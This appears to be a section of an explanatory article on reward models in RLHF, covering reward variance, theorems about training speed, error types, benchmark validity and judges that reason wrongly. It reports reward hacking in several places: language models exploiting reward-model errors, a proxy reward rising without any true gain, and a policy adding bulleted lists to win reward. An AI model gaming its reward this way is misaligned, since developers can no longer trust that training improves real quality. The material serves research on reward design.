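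Gleave and colleagues suggest two further uses of distances. If the true reward exists but is hard to query, researchers can learn a good approximation once and compare other models with that. If the approximation is within 0.05 of the true reward and a new model is within 0.10 of the approximation, the new model is within 0.15 of the true reward. If there is no true reward, researchers can train several models with different methods or data and look for groups that lie close together. A large group is more likely to be right because several approaches led to a similar answer, but only if the models' errors are independent. Ten models fitted to the same feeding episodes could all learn to reward moving the spoon behind the head, and they would agree almost perfectly.

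## Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Preference accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks behaviour, but policy-gradient training also depends on how far apart the scores are. A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still score the answers a language model is likely to give so similarly that training hardly changes the language model. *Reward variance* measures how much the scores of these likely answers differ.

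### How the spread of scores drives learning

For a given prompt, let V be the average score of the language model's answers. The reward variance is the average squared distance of the scores from V:

variance = E[(r(y) − V)²]

The variance weights each answer y by how often the current language model gives it. It therefore depends on both the reward model and the language model, and it changes during training.

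In the simplest case, the language model has one adjustable number for each possible answer, called a logit, and raising the logit makes the answer more probable. Policy-gradient training changes the logit of answer y at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

Under the policy gradient, an answer's logit changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability, π(y), times its advantage. The logit barely moves if the answer's score is close to average or if the policy almost never gives that answer. The squares of these rates add up to no more than the variance of the scores, because π(y)² is never larger than π(y), so the gradient is small when the variance is low.

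Suppose a language model gives each of three answers equally often. Reward model A ranks them perfectly, but the differences between their rewards are tiny. Reward model B ranks the two worse answers in the wrong order.

| | True reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| Middling answer | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Worst answer | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
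| Variance | 0.107 | 0.0003 | 0.107 |
| Initial rise in the true average | 0.036 | 0.0018 | 0.018 |

The last row sums π(y)² times the true advantage times the reward model's advantage, which gives the initial speed at which the true average reward rises. Model B contains an error, but the true average reward initially rises ten times as fast with it as with model A. The EPIC distance doesn't reveal this problem either, because model A's scores are the true rewards divided by 20, plus a constant, and EPIC ignores both changes.

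### Rare success and low variance

A verifier that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one is perfectly accurate. If the language model succeeds with probability p, the variance of this reward is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and approaches zero as success becomes rare.

The effect on training time is easy to calculate for a model with one adjustable number, the difference between the logits for success and failure. The gradient is p(1 − p), and p itself rises at the rate p²(1 − p)². Adding up the time needed to reach a success rate of 50 per cent gives the following figures, in arbitrary units:

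| Starting success rate | Variance | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 13 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1,013 |

These times are for a learner that has the exact gradient. A real learner has to estimate it from samples, and GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every attempt fails. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) tries to recover a signal from such groups with guidance from a teacher model.

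Low variance and late rewards are separate problems. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call a reward for the finished answer "entirely sparse" because every token before the last earns zero. Yet if the model solves a problem half the time, that reward has the highest variance possible for a reward of 0 or 1. When the model rarely succeeds, partial credit or easier problems can raise the variance.

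### Three theorems about training time

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves three theorems about the link between variance and learning speed. The paper studies the usual objective in training from human feedback, which is the reward model's average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting language model.

The first theorem covers any language model that writes one token at a time. Let v be the reward variance for the starting model, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

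C · v^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. This holds for both the reward model's score and the true reward, however accurate the reward model is. The constant C depends on the size of the gain, the weight of the penalty, the maximum length of an answer and how strongly the model's parameters affect its logits.

A small initial gradient does not by itself prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly once training begins. Razin and colleagues show that low reward variance also keeps the higher derivatives small, so the model cannot soon leave the flat region. Their theorem gives only a lower bound on training time. In the pass-or-fail example, a tenfold drop in variance made training about ten times longer, while the theorem guarantees only a factor of about 2.2.

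The second theorem compares two reward models for the same starting policy. One is perfectly accurate, but training with it can take arbitrarily long. The other ranks one good answer above everything else and puts all the remaining pairs in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, it ranks at most 999 of 499,500 pairs correctly, or 0.2 per cent. Training with it can still raise the true reward quickly, in a time roughly inversely proportional to the good answer's starting probability. A more general version of the theorem gives similar results for almost any two levels of accuracy. An accurate reward model can therefore teach well or badly, depending on its scores.

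According to the third theorem, the better of two reward models can depend on the language model being trained. Suppose two answers are equally good, and each reward model gives a high score to only one of them. A language model that often gives the first answer learns quickly from the reward model that scores it highly. The other reward model gives nearly all of that language model's answers the same low score, so the reward variance is close to zero and learning is slow. For a language model that often gives the second answer, the result is reversed.

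All three theorems assume exact gradients and extremely small training steps. The second and third also assume a separate logit for every answer, whereas a real language model shares parameters between answers.

### The Pythia-2.8B experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward and fitted five reward models to its rankings of pairs of answers. Some pairs were *on-policy*, meaning that the starting model had written both answers, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset. The share of prompts with on-policy pairs ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across the five models.

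The sixth reward model ranked responses in the same order as ArmoRM but had scores that were closer together. The researchers put all the rewards on the same scale and trained Pythia on each one three times, with six passes through the prompts each time. For comparison, they also trained Pythia directly on ArmoRM.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
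|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version of ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain, at 0.94.

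The negative correlations for accuracy partly reflect the design, since the researchers built one reward model to be perfectly accurate but teach slowly. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ with other reward models. Among the five learned models, variance and accuracy on Pythia's answers were almost perfectly correlated (above 0.99 by the table's figures). Determining which property helped therefore requires the squeezed model as well.

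In the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. This resembles the Enduro result of 2017, but human insight cannot have contributed here, because ArmoRM supplied every label. The learned models disagreed with the true reward on at least a third of the pairs that Pythia generated. A reward model can therefore produce faster early progress than the true reward without matching it closely.

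The learned reward models lost this advantage with enough training. The true reward levelled off sooner than it did with ArmoRM, and it could fall as the language model exploited the reward model's errors. The reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but poor on Pythia's own answers worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

### Different teachers for different language models

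In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama language models with four public reward models, which scored between 65.4 and 90.9 on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark. The reward model that produced the largest true gain differed between language models and was not always the most accurate.

High variance alone was not enough either. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest benchmark score of the reward models but the highest variance with every language model. Training raised the reward it assigned more than it did for any other reward model, but there was no matching rise in the true reward. In the extreme case, a reward model that gave each answer its own fixed random score would have plenty of variance but no information about quality.

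Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1, which raises their variance, did not change the pattern. When the true gradient is tiny, noise can dominate its estimate, and multiplying the scores also enlarges the noise. Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models to leave a larger gap between good and bad answers, and note that combining several reward models makes it less likely that all the scores are flat at once. How best to increase useful variance is still an open question.

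### Errors that help and errors that stall training

Variance describes the whole set of scores but doesn't show which mistakes matter. Some of the same researchers took up this question in a follow-up. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort the errors of a reward model by their effect on policy-gradient training:

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| Wrong score, but below the current average | Benign: the answer loses probability anyway |
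| Wrong score for an answer the model almost never gives | Benign: the answer hardly affects the gradient |
| Low score for a mediocre answer | Can be beneficial: the model avoids getting stuck on it |
| Middling score for a bad but common answer | Harmful: the model can get stuck on it |
| Top score for a bad answer | Harmful: reward hacking |

The first error is not benign if it affects the best answer, because the model then has no reason to learn that answer.

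The beneficial error follows from the same formula for the logits. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.01. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3. The remaining 0.69 is spread evenly over 69 bad answers with a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the two better answers' logits start to rise at these rates:

best: 0.01 × (1 + 0.44) = 0.0144

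mediocre: 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.44) = 0.372

The mediocre answer's logit rises about 26 times as fast as the best answer's, only because the model already gives the mediocre answer more often. This takes probability from the best answer as well as from the bad ones. Once the model gives the mediocre answer almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best answer then has an advantage of only 0.2 and a tiny probability, so its logit hardly moves.

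If a reward model instead wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98. The best answer's logit rises at a rate of about 0.02, every other logit falls slightly, and the model learns the best answer without first learning the mediocre one. Shang and colleagues prove that the difference in training time can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Their proof covers a single prompt with exact gradients and answers that share no features. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it may help the model learn the best one, and the delay can disappear. If their features point in opposite directions, the model may never learn the best answer.

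In this example, choosing a reward by its starting variance would lead to the worse choice. The starting variance is about 0.70 for the true reward and 0.04 for the reward with the error, yet the model learns better from the second. The true reward has high variance at first because it scores mediocre answers above bad ones. That variance nearly vanishes once the model has settled on the mediocre answer.

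### Partial credit can trap the model

The same effect can make a dense reward worse than a sparse one. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only if the answer followed both.

If the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could end up teaching it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. If it initially followed both instructions about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. The starting rates did not explain every result, since some models learned both instructions quickly with partial credit even though the all-or-nothing reward failed.

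Partial credit helps when success is rare, as found earlier, but it can slow learning if complete success happens occasionally and partial success is far more common. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues in which training started with partial credit and later switched to rewarding only complete success. When the starting model almost never succeeded completely, this two-stage approach worked better than rewarding only complete success from the start.

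### A measure of accuracy that forgives harmless errors

Shang and colleagues also used their categories to adjust preference accuracy. In the standard test, a reward model has to score a preferred answer above one or more rejected answers. Under *harm-aware accuracy*, a wrong order also counts as correct if every rejected answer scores below the language model's current average score. Suppose that average is 0.5, the preferred answer gets 0.2 and the rejected one gets 0.3. This isn't counted as an error, because training will tend to make both answers less likely.

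This is sensible if the preferred answer is mediocre. If it is excellent, the reward model has failed to encourage it but still gets a perfect score. Rankings alone do not show whether the preferred answer is mediocre or excellent.

To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and again used ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the true gains better than standard accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 for every version and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to answers that the language model was likely to produce did not consistently help.

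These tests used prompts from the training set. Accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicted the gains much less well. Developers who compare reward models using a public ranking usually have only this weaker evidence.

### Benchmarks and training results

Doubts about benchmarks predate these experiments. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained language models with several reward models and compared the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. Among the top reward models of that time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. Frick and colleagues then built a benchmark from 16,038 human votes and from tasks with checkable answers, and chose measures by how well they matched the Chatbot Arena results.

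Their training method was direct preference optimisation, according to a later paper by Lai and co-workers. This method uses a fixed set of ranked pairs, so the language model cannot find new outputs that the reward model scores wrongly, as it can in policy-gradient training. A benchmark that predicts results under one method may not predict them under the other.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the RewardBench benchmark. It has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users, and in most categories the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. Random guessing gets 25 per cent, and leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original. One category also tests the size of the differences between rewards. If a question has several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, the gap between correct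 and incorrect answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. High reward variance is useful in training only if it comes from differences like those between correct and incorrect answers.

Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with results when the reward model chose the best of several finished answers, but Malik and colleagues describe the scores as only a helpful signal for PPO training. The trained model could become significantly worse if the reward model and the language model came from different families, even when the reward model ranked high on the benchmark. Razin and colleagues' third theorem may explain this, but so may differences in the reward model's accuracy on the language model's own answers.

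*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also compares its rankings with training results. Its 2,830 pairs of answers test whether a reward model can recognise what a particular user wants when both answers are good in general. The best model reached 75.94 per cent accuracy in its strongest category. The paper ranks six reward models by accuracy and by the quality of a small language model trained with each one using PPO. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier personalised benchmarks.

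Ma and colleagues present this as strong evidence that their benchmark predicts training results. But with only six models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The many test pairs make each model's accuracy more certain, but the comparison still has only six models.

### Two judges with similar scores

A reward model's accuracy can also obscure the reasons for its choices. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied *generative reward models*, which write an explanation before choosing the better of two answers. It compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a larger model trained specifically for judging. Their scores differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks.

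| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on Frick and colleagues' human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct choices with a wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct choices with a wrong reason, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Correct choices with a wrong reason, human votes | 36.9% | 62.4% |

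Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, but the average score of the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

In one example of a judge being right for the wrong reason, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and happens to use a bulleted list, while the other is cold and clinical. A judge that prefers the first answer because of the list ranks the pair correctly. But a language model trained by that judge can get more reward by adding lists, without becoming more sympathetic. The benchmark cannot reveal the mistake if lists and good answers go together in its pairs, just as the spoon-feeding tests could not reveal a reward for moving the spoon too far.

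A stricter measure counts a choice as correct only if both the choice and the reason are right. Across the judges that Lai and colleagues used for training, this measure correlated with the trained models' performance at 0.92 to 0.96, while ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38. Training Qwen3-14B as a judge on the correct choices alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but the share of correct choices with wrong reasons rose from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent.

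Qwen3-8B improved more when trained with a judge that had been rewarded only when both its choice and its reason were right. The model's average score on eight tests was 53.9 before this training, 59.4 after training with a 14-billion-parameter judge that had learned from choices alone, and 61.7 after training with one that had also learned from reasons.

The high correlations come from a few related judges, and the collapse with RRM-32B may account for much of the correlation. Another AI model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote the benchmark's reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them, so the measure partly tests agreement with Gemini. A judge's written reason also may not be the real cause of its choice. Even so, the comparison shows that two judges with almost equal accuracy on three benchmarks can produce opposite training results.

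### Where accuracy matters most

Accuracy matters more the longer training lasts. A reward model with high variance changes the language model quickly, and its errors determine whether those changes eventually become harmful. In the Pythia experiments, training with accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with less change to the language model, which is useful to developers who want to keep its other abilities.

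To teach well, a reward model needs to be accurate on the answers the language model currently gives. Pan and colleagues point out that training moves the language model further and further from the text the reward model learned from. Accuracy measured at the start can therefore be out of date before training ends.

Variance no longer matters if the reward model only chooses among finished answers. In *best-of-N* selection, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for this, because it always picks the best of the N answers.

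The ranking of the two reward models from the first example reverses in this task. Only the order of the scores matters here, so a lead of 0.02 points is as good as a lead of 0.4. The accurate but nearly flat model A achieves an average true reward of 0.68 when choosing between two randomly drawn answers. Model B achieves 0.59 because it picks the worst answer over the middling one.

An imperfect reward model can still choose bad answers, particularly when there are many candidates. Frick and colleagues had reward models choose from up to 32 answers to the same question. With more candidates, it is more likely that at least one is correct, but also that one gets a high score because of an error in the reward model. On a set of programming problems, many of the reward models chose worse answers once the number of candidates grew large.
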